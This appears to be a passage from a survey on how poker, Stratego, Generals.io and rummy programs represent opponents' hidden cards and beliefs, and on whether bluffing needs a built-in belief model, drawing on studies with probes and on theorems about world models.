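Pluribus does represent beliefs of a kind. For each player, itself included, it tracks the probability that an outside observer would assign to each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. Each probability starts at 1/1,326. At the end of each betting round, Pluribus updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, raising them for hands that would have made the observed actions more likely.

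Inferring a player's hand from their bets requires a model of how that player acts with each hand. Pluribus has its own policy but not its opponents' policies. As Brown and Sandholm explain, it calculates how it would have acted in an opponent's place and uses that as its model of the opponent. It therefore estimates what a copy of Pluribus would be holding after the same bets. Even its own range, the probability of each hand it could hold given its bets, is approximate, because it updates the range with a policy averaged over the search but acts on the policy from the final step.

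Earlier programs for two players handled the same information differently. Libratus, also by Brown and Sandholm, searched only when it could calculate all the way to the end of the hand, so it didn't need to estimate the value of unfinished situations. DeepStack (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) stopped sooner and used a neural network to estimate what each hand was worth at that point, given the pot, the shared cards and both players' ranges. The network needed the ranges because a hand's value depends on what the other player is likely to hold and on what each player's betting has revealed.

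DeepStack stores less information between decisions than Pluribus does. It stores its own range and, for each hand the opponent might have, a limit on what she can expect to earn with it, but it doesn't store her range. It changes neither record when she acts. When its turn comes, it looks for a policy that keeps her expected earnings with each possible hand within that hand's limit, which protects it whatever she holds. It works out ranges for her during this calculation and discards them afterwards. DeepStack beat professionals in a study of 44,000 hands, so a program can play well without keeping a running estimate of its opponent's cards.

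Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, made beliefs central to their program ReBeL. They illustrate this with a card game in which two players each get one card from a pack of 52 and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, the players can't see their own cards. On each turn, a player announces how likely she would be to take each action with each possible card, and a referee who can see her card picks an action with those probabilities. Everyone can then work out the same 104 probabilities, 52 for each player's card. As in chess, neither player has private information, but the position now includes these probabilities. Brown and colleagues call such a position a public belief state.

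The two versions are strategically identical if the players' policies are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. This holds in self-play, which is how ReBeL trains. Its networks take a public belief state as input and estimate the value of each hand in that state. Its search then uses those values to choose an action. ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading two-player specialist, by 165 milli-big-blinds per game over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69.

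### Whose beliefs are these?

When the bettor in the pot-of-1 game bluffs with half of his losing hands, the public belief state after a bet gives a one-third chance that he is bluffing, which is what an opponent who knew his policy would believe. If his policy is common knowledge, he also believes that she believes this, she believes that he believes she does, and so on. Because the probability is the same at every level, one list of probabilities can represent all of these beliefs about beliefs.

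Real opponents may believe something else. One who thinks the bettor never bluffs will put the chance of a bluff at zero, and one who thinks he bets every hand will put it at a half. In the public belief state, the chance is one third in all of these cases, because it is calculated from a policy that the players are assumed to share and doesn't depend on what a particular opponent thinks.

ReBeL has to play against opponents whose policies it doesn't know, and assuming that they follow the policy it calculates for them could make it exploitable. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where the stakes double whenever either player chooses scissors, the equilibrium is to play rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. If a program's calculation is slightly off, at 40.01% rock and 39.99% paper, and the program assumes the first player really plays this way, its best response is to play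 paper every time. An opponent who knows this can play scissors every time. To avoid this problem, ReBeL picks a random step of its own calculation and assumes that everyone's policy matches the one from that step. Brown and colleagues prove that, with accurate enough value estimates, this gives approximately equilibrium play on average. The beliefs ReBeL acts on are therefore partly the result of a random draw, which is a sensible way to avoid being exploited but would be an odd way to estimate what the other player is thinking.

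Under the grades of representation set out earlier, the beliefs in ReBeL and Pluribus are built in, and the designers made the programs use them to choose actions. They are beliefs about the cards, from the viewpoint of an observer who knows the assumed policies. Neither program separately represents an actual opponent's opinion as something that could be mistaken.

The opponent's viewpoint still matters to the calculation. Moravčík and colleagues quote von Neumann's description of bluffing as asking "what is the other man going to think I mean to do". They note that what an opponent's actions reveal depends on what she knows about our cards, which depends on what our own actions reveal. CFR handles this circular dependence by adjusting both players' policies until each is a good response to the other, without reasoning step by step through what each player thinks the other is thinking.

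### Learned bluffs in smaller games

Programs had learned to bluff in simpler settings long before Pluribus. In *Learning to Bluff*, Hurwitz and Marwala (2007) trained four neural networks to play Lerpa, a trick-taking card game in which players first choose to play or fold. Each network's inputs were its own cards and which players had stayed in, and it learned to predict how many chips it would win. The first one learned to fold every hand, because folding never lost chips, until the researchers forced it to play its first 200 hands.

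Hurwitz and Marwala's evidence of bluffing is a single deal that their agents played repeatedly. An agent called Randy stayed in with a poor hand, and Roderick, who had a good one, folded. Randy kept losing every trick to a third agent and eventually gave up. Roderick then began to play, so Hurwitz and Marwala infer that Randy's bluff had been keeping him out. Roderick had clearly learned to respond to Randy's decision, but the bluff never won Randy anything. The example is consistent with their conclusion that bluffing is a matter of playing the odds, but it is weak evidence for it.

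Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025), in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, counted bluffs on a much larger scale. In their version of Leduc hold'em, each of two players gets one card from a full pack, and one shared card appears after the first round of betting. They compared CFR with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns to predict each action's long-run reward and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. The two learners trained against each other for 100,000 games and then played 100,000 more.

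The researchers counted bluffs in two ways. The simpler method counted any raise with an unpaired card below a 10. The stricter one looked for raises with hands weaker than those that usually made them, provided that raising also paid better than a passive action. CFR attempted more bluffs by both measures, but the opponent folded about equally often:

| | CFR | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Folds to a bluff, simple measure | 36% | 34% |
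| Folds to a bluff, strict measure | 37% | 39% |

Začiragić and colleagues suggest that CFR bluffs more because an equilibrium policy has to stay unpredictable, while DQN bluffs only when it predicts a profit. The experiment can't establish this, because CFR's policy was probably some way from equilibrium. They trained CFR against DQN instead of against itself, and it had not settled by the end. The simple measure probably also counts some ordinary bets on the better hand as bluffs. Before the shared card appears, a 9 beats more than half of the cards an opponent could hold, and CFR's "bluffs" by this measure were most common with the 7, 8 and 9. The study does show that two quite different learning algorithms learned to raise with weak hands without being programmed to deceive.

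### Poker programs in 2026

The strongest programs still aim at equilibrium. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) describe their company's program, GTO Wizard AI, which combines self-play training with calculation during the hand. In a 150,000-hand match, it beat Slumbot, the champion of the last annual computer poker competition, by 194 milli-big-blinds per hand. Strong professionals typically win about 50. Like Pluribus, GTO Wizard AI doesn't model or adjust to particular opponents.

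Provost and colleagues also had general-purpose language models play 5,000 hands each against it. The best of those they tested by March 2026, GPT-5.3, lost 160 milli-big-blinds per hand. The much older GPT-4 lost 1,362, about twice what it would have lost by folding whenever it could. The models seemed to reason about the hand they had instead of the range of hands they might have. Facing an opening raise, for example, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent could infer what it held. Two months later, *PokerSkill* (2026) reported that a language model given written rules of play, but no poker training or equilibrium calculations, performed within the range of specialised programs on the same benchmark.

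These scores are a poor measure of how well a model bluffs. Because GTO Wizard AI does not adapt, a model's score drops when it takes actions that lose money against equilibrium play, but not when it takes good actions at the wrong rate. Likewise, in the pot-of-1 game, if the caller keeps calling half the time, the bettor earns the same however often he bluffs.

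## Can a program bluff with no belief model built into it?

Pluribus and ReBeL bluff, but they also have belief tracking built in, so neither shows whether bluffing requires it. The board game Stratego allows a better comparison, because strong programs exist both with and without a built-in belief model.

Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces on her side of a ten-by-ten board, and the players then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both pieces' ranks and the lower-ranked piece leaves the board. The Spy is the weakest piece that can move, but it captures the 10, the highest-ranked piece, if it attacks. Scouts rank just above the Spy, at 2, and can cross any number of empty squares in a straight line. Bombs and the Flag never move, and a player wins by capturing the opponent's Flag.

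Pluribus keeps a probability for each possible poker hand, but a Stratego opponent can arrange her pieces in more than 10³³ ways, far too many for a program to track each one like this.

### How DeepNash learns

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a program that does not estimate the opponent's arrangement of pieces. It has no "explicit opponent model tracking belief space". A neural network takes in the board and the last 40 moves and gives a probability for each possible move. It learned entirely from self-play.

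In the pot-of-1 game, the bluffing and calling rates circled the equilibrium during training, and only their averages approached it. Averaging is awkward with neural networks because it requires storing every past version or training another network to approximate the average. DeepNash's learning rule, regularised Nash dynamics, instead changes the game so that the policies stop circling. It repeats three steps.

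First, it transforms the reward. Each player has a reference policy, which can start as almost anything, and the reward *r* for an action *a* becomes

*r* − *η* log(*π*(*a*) / *π*ref(*a*)) + *η* log(*π*′(*a*′) / *π*′ref(*a*′))

Here *π*(*a*) is the probability with which the player now takes the action, *π*ref(*a*) is the probability under her reference policy, and the primes mark the same quantities for her opponent. When a player takes an action more often than her reference policy would, her reward falls and her opponent's rises by the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum. The constant *η* sets the size of this adjustment.

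Second, the policies adjust until they settle. An action becomes more likely if it earns more than the player's average and less likely if it earns less. This process can cycle forever under the original rewards, but under the transformed rewards it always approaches a single resting point. That point is not yet an equilibrium of the original game, because the penalty keeps both players near their reference policies.

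Third, the resting point becomes the new reference policy, and the process starts again. In the exact version of the procedure, the successive resting points converge to an equilibrium of the original game.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate the rule with matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match and the other if they differ, so each should choose heads half the time. Both reference policies start at 99.9% heads, and *η* is 0.2. The paper gives the first resting point, and the same calculation gives the next two.

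| Resting point | Matcher plays heads | Opponent plays heads |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 90% | 26% |
| 2 | 47% | 39% |
| 3 | 48% | 50% |

In Stratego, the network only approximates these steps. Nobody can measure how far the result is from equilibrium, because finding the best response to DeepNash would take too much computation. The evidence that the method worked therefore comes from the program's results in play. In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on Gravon, an online games site, and reached third place in the site's rankings.

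### What DeepNash gets as input

Although DeepNash has no belief model in the sense its designers meant, its input includes some simple probabilities. For each opposing piece, the network receives the probability of each type, assuming that every arrangement the rules allow is equally likely. It also receives the probabilities that the opponent would calculate for DeepNash's pieces on the same assumption. For example, if nobody has revealed a piece, any piece that has moved has a 1 in 33 chance of being the 10, because 33 of each player's 40 pieces can move.

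These figures don't account for how a player would behave with each piece. A piece that has chased an enemy 8 across the board is still given a 1 in 33 chance of being the 10, although any human opponent would suspect a high rank. A Stratego bluff exploits that suspicion. The network receives the recent moves as input and might infer a piece's rank from them, but nobody designed it to.

The designers did add one rule of this kind by hand. It assumes, among other things, that a 10 would capture a known 8 or 9 whenever it could do so safely. If a piece passes up such a capture, the program sets the probability that the piece is the 10 to zero. Perolat and colleagues report that the rule helped mostly by tracking more accurately what human opponents knew about DeepNash's own pieces, which prevented some inconsistent bluffs. For instance, a piece that has just passed up a safe capture of a 9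 can't convincingly pose as the 10. The rule seemed to help against people, but it did not significantly raise DeepNash's win rate against a copy without it. DeepNash could bluff without the rule, but the rule's crude estimate of what opponents could infer made some bluffs more believable.

DeepNash also looks two moves ahead to avoid obvious blunders. This check doesn't estimate which pieces the opponent probably has, and affected fewer than 1.5% of DeepNash's turns on Gravon.

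### The published bluffs

In one Gravon game, DeepNash used an unrevealed Scout to chase the opponent's 8, as a player might with the 10. The opponent apparently took the Scout for the 10, led it towards his Spy and attacked, losing the Spy. In another game, DeepNash moved an unrevealed Scout close to the opponent's 10, where it could easily pass for a Spy. This let DeepNash capture a 5 with a 7 a few moves later.

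In a third example, DeepNash advanced its real 10, and the opponent attacked it with an 8, apparently because he thought the advance was a bluff. Perolat and colleagues call this a negative bluff, in which a strong piece passes for a weak one. It also resembles an ordinary case of betting a winning hand and being called. In the pot-of-1 game, bluffs are worthwhile because they make opponents call strong hands. The same could be true here, since an opponent who had never met a bluffing Scout would have less reason to attack an advancing piece with an 8.

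The first Scout game is good evidence that a program can bluff without a built-in belief model. The program used a weak piece the way players use a strong one, and it gained because the opponent responded as if the piece were strong. The examples are much weaker evidence about why the program made these moves. Perolat and colleagues chose them from games that often last hundreds of moves, and say they use words like "deception" because a human observer might naturally describe the play that way. The opponents' beliefs are also inferred from their moves.

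Three selected games can't show how often DeepNash bluffs or whether its bluffs improve its results on average. They also can't rule out that it chases an 8 with almost any unrevealed piece. A better test would be to take many such positions, change only the hidden rank of the chasing piece, and compare how often the network continues the chase. If it chased with the 10 and with some Scouts but rarely with middle-ranked pieces, its play would resemble von Neumann's solution to poker, in which a player bets with the best and worst hands.

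DeepNash also keeps information hidden when it is not bluffing. In one position it could have captured a 6 with its 9 but gave that move zero probability, probably because the capture would have revealed the 9. In another it had lost a 7 and an 8 but estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. All its remaining pieces were still hidden, while the opponent had revealed his 10, his 9 and several other high pieces. Self-play had evidently trained the network to value concealment. The next section discusses whether the network had also learned to encode its opponent's beliefs.

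### Ataraxos and its belief network

In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) instead trained a network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Their program, Ataraxos, first learned to arrange and move its pieces through self-play. As with DeepNash, a penalty kept the policies from cycling, but this penalty pulled the move network towards random moves rather than an earlier policy, and it weakened as training went on. The researchers then had the finished program play itself and trained a separate belief network on those games, in which they knew every piece's identity.

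The belief network predicts the opponent's pieces one at a time, basing each prediction on the earlier ones, so each run produces a complete arrangement. Before every move, Ataraxos samples a set of these arrangements. It tries each legal move against them, uses the move network to play both sides for the rest of a 40-move sequence, and estimates its chance of winning from each final position. It runs 1,000 of these simulations per turn, in about 1.3 seconds, and shifts its move probabilities towards the moves that did best.

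In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history. It won 15, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer had three weeks and was paid extra for each win or draw. Like Pluribus, which also beat experts, Ataraxos did not adapt to its opponent. Niemeijer knew this, so he could safely look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly.

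Ataraxos's belief network represents the opponent's hidden pieces. It was trained to predict the true type of each one, and never to predict what the opponent thought about Ataraxos's pieces. Because it learned only from self-play, it infers the opponent's pieces as if the opponent played like Ataraxos.

The search can still estimate whether a bluff is likely to work. In each simulation, the copy of the move network that plays the opponent's side chooses its moves without seeing Ataraxos's hidden pieces. If Ataraxos advances a Scout as if it were a 10 and the simulated opponent retreats, the advance gets a good score. The search is predicting what the opponent will do. The opponent's mistaken belief affects the result, but no part of the search has to represent that belief.

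### Generals.io

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which each player starts with one base, called a general, and builds armies to capture the opponent's. Players see only their own squares and those next to them, though a scoreboard shows each side's total army and territory. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network for the two-player game with a standard policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected and less likely when they turn out worse. The reward depended only on whether the program won or lost. The program has no search and no separate belief model, but its input includes a record of where it last saw enemy armies.

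After a week of training on four GPUs, the program finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial on the public site. It beat the two highest-rated human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. It also won all 13 of its ranked games against Human.exe, a hand-written program that explicitly tracks where hidden armies might be and infers the location of the enemy general. These wins show only that such tracking can't replace a good policy. They don't show that tracking is useless, because the two programs differ in almost everything else.

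The result is less informative about bluffing. Straka and colleagues describe feints in the game, such as threatening one side of the map to hide an attack on the other, but they did not measure how often their program used them. They found a part of the network whose activity tracked the likely position of the enemy general, but they did not establish whether the program used that activity to choose moves.

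### What a belief model adds

Ataraxos is probably much stronger than DeepNash. In demonstrations at the Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost nine in 2023, and Ataraxos won 38 and lost two in 2025. Sokota and colleagues note that few top players still used Gravon when DeepNash competed there, and that its opponents didn't know they were facing a program. The two programs have never played each other, because DeepMind told the researchers that DeepNash's code no longer works. The difference in strength can't all be due to the belief network, since Ataraxos also learned more efficiently, from about a thirtieth as many games.

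A fairer test compares versions of Ataraxos that share the same move network. Sokota and colleagues rated three of them on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%.

| Version | Elo rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Move network alone | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
| Search, with every arrangement the rules allow equally likely | 2148 | 2108–2188 |
| Search, with the belief network | 2218 | 2177–2266 |

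Search with the belief network adds 123 points, for an expected score of about 67% against the move network alone. The belief network seems to account for rather more than half of this gain, although the last two intervals overlap slightly. The belief network helps because a program must guess the hidden pieces before it can look ahead in Stratego, and more realistic guesses make the simulations more useful.

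The gain also depends on a limit that Ataraxos normally places on how far the search can move it away from the move network's own probabilities. When the researchers removed that limit, its rating fell to 1733, far below that of the move network alone, because the search had found moves that exploited quirks in the simulated opponent that other opponents didn't share.

The clearest evidence that a program can do without a belief network comes from Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side that takes more bluffing to play well. The belief network for Barrage was still in training when the matches began, so the move network first played alone, without search. It played 50 games against each of three leading players.

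| Opponent | Version | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg | Move network alone | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot | Move network alone | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer | Move network alone | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer | Search with belief network | 31 | 14 | 5 |

The three results together are hard to explain by luck, though the narrow first win over Niemeijer could have been lucky. The version with search then did better against him, even though he had already played 50 games against a program with the same opening arrangements and a similar style.

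Sokota and colleagues don't count the bluffs in these games. Players who faced Ataraxos said that it used some bluffs less often than people do and used others that people consider too risky, but they did not separate the move network's contribution from the search's. Still, it would be surprising if the move network had won these matches without bluffing. All three opponents knew that it would not adapt, and over 50 games they could have learned to retreat from every piece that advanced like a strong one. Most likely, bluffing comes from self-play, as it does in poker, and a belief model makes the program stronger by giving its search realistic positions to work from.

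## Do networks trained only to win come to encode what opponents hide or believe?

Without a separate belief model, the Barrage version of Ataraxos's move network beat leading players. It may still have formed something like one during self-play, since a network could learn to work out what an opponent's pieces are if that helped it win. Researchers who use probes to look for such knowledge have some evidence that networks encode what an opponent holds, but almost none that networks trained only to win encode what an opponent believes.

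### How a probe works

To test whether a poker network encodes the opponent's card, a researcher has it play many hands and records the activations in one of its layers and the card the opponent held at each decision. She leaves the network unchanged, trains a probe to predict the card from the activations, and tests the probe on new hands. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. A more powerful probe might compute the card from betting records that the network merely passes along.

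A probe's score means little without a baseline. Naming the right card half the time is no better than guessing when there are two equally likely cards, but much better when there are 20. The simplest baselines guess at random or always give the most common answer. A stricter one trains the same kind of probe on the network's input, to check whether the network has added anything. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used this baseline with language models that played simple games. The baseline scored close to the probe when predicting an opponent's fixed strategy, which is roughly a tally of the opponent's past actions. It stayed near chance when predicting the opponent's type, which takes more inference.

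Even a probe that beats every baseline can't show that the network uses the decoded information to choose its moves. Many game-playing networks also estimate their chance of winning, and the network might use information about the opponent's cards only for that estimate.

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) tested whether language models playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma use information encoded in their activations. They found a direction in the activations that separated messages about mutual benefit from self-interested ones, and removed the component along it each time a model chose an action. They then let the game continue, because one changed action alters everything the players respond to afterwards. The models switched between actions more often than before. The direction concerned the content of messages rather than the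 partner's beliefs, but the same method would suit a program that bluffs.

### A rummy program and its opponent's cards

In two-player Indian Rummy, each player holds 13 cards and tries to arrange all of them into runs and sets. On each turn, a player takes either the top card of a face-up discard pile or an unseen card from the deck, and then discards a card face up. Taking a card from the pile can improve a hand quickly, but it shows the opponent what the player is collecting.

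Mohan (2026), in *IRumAI*, trained a network to play this game. The network first copied moves from 10,000 games that a scripted program had played against itself. It then improved by trial and error against two weaker scripted programs, with small extra rewards for reducing its unmatched cards. It won 53.9% of its games against the strongest scripted program, although that program searches through possible hands and the network does not.

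Mohan then trained a linear probe to predict which of the 52 cards the opponent held. The data came from 6,000 games against three of the scripted programs. The baseline was a card counter that gives the opponent an equal chance of holding each card not known to be elsewhere.

| | Random guessing | Card counting | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.500 | 0.710 | 0.744 |
| Opponent's cards found in the top 13 guesses | 24.9% | 37.3% | 47.2% |

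AUC is the probability that a method ranks a card the opponent holds above one she doesn't, with ties counting as half. The probe beat card counting by 3.4 percentage points on AUC and by 9.9 points on the other measure. About six of the probe's 13 best guesses were cards the opponent held, compared with about five for card counting.

Mohan concludes that the network has learned to get information from the opponent's draws and discards. This may be right, but the comparison favors the probe. When an opponent takes a card from the pile and keeps it, everyone knows she has it. The card counter, as Mohan describes it, gives that card no more weight than any other unseen card, but the network receives a list of the opponent's pick-ups as part of its input. The probe might do better only because the activations retain this list.

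A rough calculation suggests this could matter a lot. The card counter's score of 37.3% corresponds to guessing from about 35 cards the opponent might hold. Suppose the opponent has kept three cards from the pile. A card counter that tracked those cards would identify all three, and its other ten guesses would find 10 × 10/32, or about three more. It would then identify 47% of the hand, the same as the probe. Tracking one or two such cards would be enough to match the probe's AUC. Mohan doesn't report how many such cards opponents usually held, so we can't tell how much of the probe's advantage would remain.

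The probe also had the advantage of learning from the real hands of the same programs it was tested on. The two training opponents try to get rid of unmatched high-penalty cards, so they probably hold low cards more often than they would by chance. A probe could learn this without any information from the network. Training the same probe on the network's input would deal with both problems, but Mohan doesn't report doing so.

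On the four-grade scale, the opponent's cards are readable in this network, but it isn't clear that the network's own computation makes them so. Mohan didn't alter the activations to see whether the network's discards changed, so there is no evidence that the information affects its play. The result also has little bearing on second-order beliefs, because the two training opponents follow nearly identical fixed rules. The network can learn their regular habits, but they have few beliefs about its hand for it to track.

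### A transformer trained on poker records

Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, looked for beliefs in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it to fill in missing parts of more than two million records of six-player Texas hold'em. Simple programs had generated these hands using estimates of their winning chances and randomly assigned habits, such as how often to bluff. The transformer never played a hand, so its training did not reward it for misleading anyone.

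A linear probe identified the category of a player's hand, such as a pair, about 80% of the time, and a nonlinear probe about 98%. This mainly shows that the model encodes the cards it can see. For a test involving uncertainty, Kamel and colleagues hid all the private cards except one player's and used simulation to estimate that player's chance of winning. A nonlinear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with these estimates, so they accounted for about a third of the variation.

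The model may not have calculated these chances itself. Its input included the player's own cards and the shared cards, which are enough for a rough estimate. The probe also worked best in the earliest layers, where the model has done the least processing. Those layers may encode only the cards, with the nonlinear probe estimating the chances from them. Kamel and colleagues suggest instead that the probe does worse in later layers because they discard details that don't help with prediction.

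Their theory suggests a stricter test. They prove that if a model assigns a probability to every possible hidden state of the game, the probability of any future event is a weighted sum of those probabilities. For instance, the chance that a player folds is the sum, over her possible hands, of each hand's probability times how often she folds it. If the model stores these probabilities in a simple form, a linear probe should be able to predict such events. The result for winning chances came from a nonlinear probe, so it doesn't test this.

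A player's winning chances also differ from the opponent's belief about the player's cards. The chances depend on those cards, which the opponent can't see and has to judge from the betting. An appendix lists edits to the activations among the paper's methods, but Kamel and colleagues report no experiment that uses them, so their finding shows at most that winning chances are readable from the activations.

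There is better evidence that transformers can encode probabilities. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes one that learned to predict symbols from a random process with three hidden states. Someone who knew how the process worked could estimate the probability of each state from the symbols. Those three probabilities add up to one, so each possible belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can arise form an intricate fractal. A linear map from the transformer's activations closely reproduced that fractal. The map is very unlikely to have produced such a detailed pattern by itself, so the beliefs can clearly be read from the activations. But a random process has no beliefs, so this result doesn't show whether a network can encode what an opponent believes.

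Networks trained for reward can also learn to track hidden facts. Lambrechts and Bolland (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, studied networks that carry a memory from one step to the next. During training, the memory came to share more information with correct beliefs about hidden facts that mattered for reward, and less with beliefs about facts that didn't. Networks whose memories shared more information with the correct beliefs also earned more reward. These correlations show that the beliefs can be read from the memory, but not that the network uses them to choose its actions. They do suggest that a game-playing network would track an opponent's beliefs only if this helped it win.

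### Does competence require a model of the opponent?

Some researchers have tried to prove what a capable agent must encode without looking inside it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent in a world with a finite number of states. Taking an action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*. The agent can pursue many goals, each made up of as many as *n* steps to complete in order. On every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe this agent's choices can estimate *P* with an error of at most

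√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot will push a stiff door 50 times. It succeeds if it first presses a left-hand button and the door then opens at most 20 times, or if it first presses a right-hand button and the door then opens more than 20 times. A competent robot presses the button for the more likely outcome. Repeating this with numbers other than 20 shows where the robot switches buttons, which is roughly how many times it expects the door to open.

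If *P* is one half and the agent is perfect, goals of 51 steps give an error of at most 0.1, and goals of 201 steps give an error of at most 0.05. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random world with 20 states. The agents failed completely at some goals, which the theorem's conditions don't allow, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error.

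An opponent with a fixed policy could count as part of the world in this theorem. The recovered model would then include how likely she is to call or fold in each situation, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a separate representation of her beliefs.

The theorem doesn't establish even this much for a typical poker program. It assumes that the agent can see the whole state of the world, but a poker player can't see the other cards. It also assumes that the probabilities never change, and in self-play they do, because the opponent keeps learning. Finally, the agent must be good at achieving many different goals, and a poker program has only one.

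Richens and colleagues also prove that the policy of an agent that cares only about the next step reveals nothing useful about *P*, even if the agent is perfect. The bettor in the pot-of-1 game is close to this case, because he makes one decision, his opponent responds, and the hand is over.

Two later papers relax some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random and can't see the whole state. The goals still concern the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, a perfect agent may not need to know the underlying world. Poker seems closer to this case, because a player sees how many chips she wins but often doesn't see the cards her opponent folded.

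Nayebi (2026) proves a result about memory in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that comes closer to card games. Suppose an agent must bet on a yes-or-no question about what will happen next. After one sequence of events the answer is "yes" 75% of the time, and after another it is "no" 75% of the time, but the agent's latest observation is the same in both cases. If its memory doesn't distinguish the two sequences, it must bet the same way after both. It then wins half of its bets, a third fewer than the three quarters it could have won. An agent that does well on such bets must therefore remember which sequence occurred.

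This gives a good reason to expect a capable poker network to remember evidence about how its opponent will respond to a bet, but less reason to expect it to represent her beliefs. If two sequences leave her with different beliefs but she will act the same way after both, the network can treat them alike. If she will act differently, the network needs to tell the sequences apart, but it could do so by remembering her past bets or her usual responses. Nayebi notes more generally that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test.

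### Probes for what someone else believes

No one seems to have published a probe for second-order beliefs in a network trained only to win. Researchers who wanted agents with such beliefs have usually built them in. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives agents an extra reward for predicting one another's beliefs. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) makes the opponent's belief an explicit variable in its learning method. *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a three-player game about a hidden tiger, in which the third player has to predict whether the second knows enough to guess what the first will do. These designs show that agents can work with beliefs about beliefs, but not that training to win would produce them.

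Such a probe would also be hard to interpret after self-play, because it could compute the opponent's belief from her cards and the betting, as in Kuhn's game. It would be especially hard to interpret for DeepNash, because the network's input already includes a simple version of what the opponent should believe about its pieces.

Stories about mistaken people avoid this problem, because what a character believes differs from what is true. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) tested two small language models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, on such stories. Probes could read both the main character's belief and the belief of an all-knowing observer from the models' activations, though they were generally better at reading the observer's.

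Unlike the rummy and poker studies, this work also tested whether the models used the information that the probes read. According to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), pushing the activations along the probes' directions changed how well the models answered questions about beliefs, even types of question that the probes hadn't been trained on. The models therefore seem to use these representations, at least when answering questions. The representations don't reach the most demanding grade, because the one for the character's belief shifted with changes in wording that shouldn't have mattered. The one for the observer's belief was much more stable.

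*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extends the approach to models that watch videos of characters in a simple grid world. Its probes could also detect whether a character's belief was true or false, and it used the probes' directions to intervene on the models. Larger models may do better, since *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (2024) reports that probes read other people's beliefs more accurately in larger models and in models with additional training. But language models learn from text full of remarks about what people think, so their representations are weak evidence of what a network would learn if trained only to win.

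Sobotka and colleagues had language models play a version of Kuhn's poker game extended to three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting, and used linear probes to predict an opponent's card from the models' activations. The probes did better than always guessing the most common card, and better than the models themselves did when asked directly. Across the games in the study, however, pushing the activations towards a particular belief had only a weak effect on what the models did. Acting optimally on the beliefs the probes found would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95% of games.

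Probes can decode these beliefs, but the beliefs affect the model's actions only weakly. *TriEx* (2026) found a clearer effect on decisions when it intervened on the beliefs that language models keep about their opponents during play. Sobotka and colleagues probed for what opponents held and how they played, but not for what an opponent thought the model held, which is the belief that a bluff exploits.

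## How does an agent exploit the habits of a particular opponent?

Equilibrium play protects a program against every opponent, but it often wins less than it could from a weak one. Pluribus used a fixed strategy, so it did not adjust its play to win more from weak opponents. If the opponent in the pot-of-1 game folds to 70% of bets instead of the equilibrium half, a bluff wins 1 with probability 0.7 and loses 1 with probability 0.3, for an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Checking a losing hand earns 0, so the bettor's best response is to bluff with every losing hand. This raises the bettor's average from 0.75 to 0.85 per deal.

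As in Kuhn's game, his calculation doesn't include her beliefs. She may fold 70% of the time because she thinks he never bluffs, because she dislikes risk, or because a programmer set that rate. His best response is the same in each case, as long as the rate doesn't change.

### Counting actions

The simplest way to estimate an opponent's folding rate is to count how often they fold. A common refinement adds a few imaginary observations at the start, so that the first real ones don't swing the estimate too far. With two imaginary folds and two imaginary calls, an opponent who folds to 14 of 20 bets gets an estimated folding rate of 16/24, or 67%. Twenty bets are weak evidence, because a player who folds half the time would still have about a 6% chance of folding to at least 14 of them.

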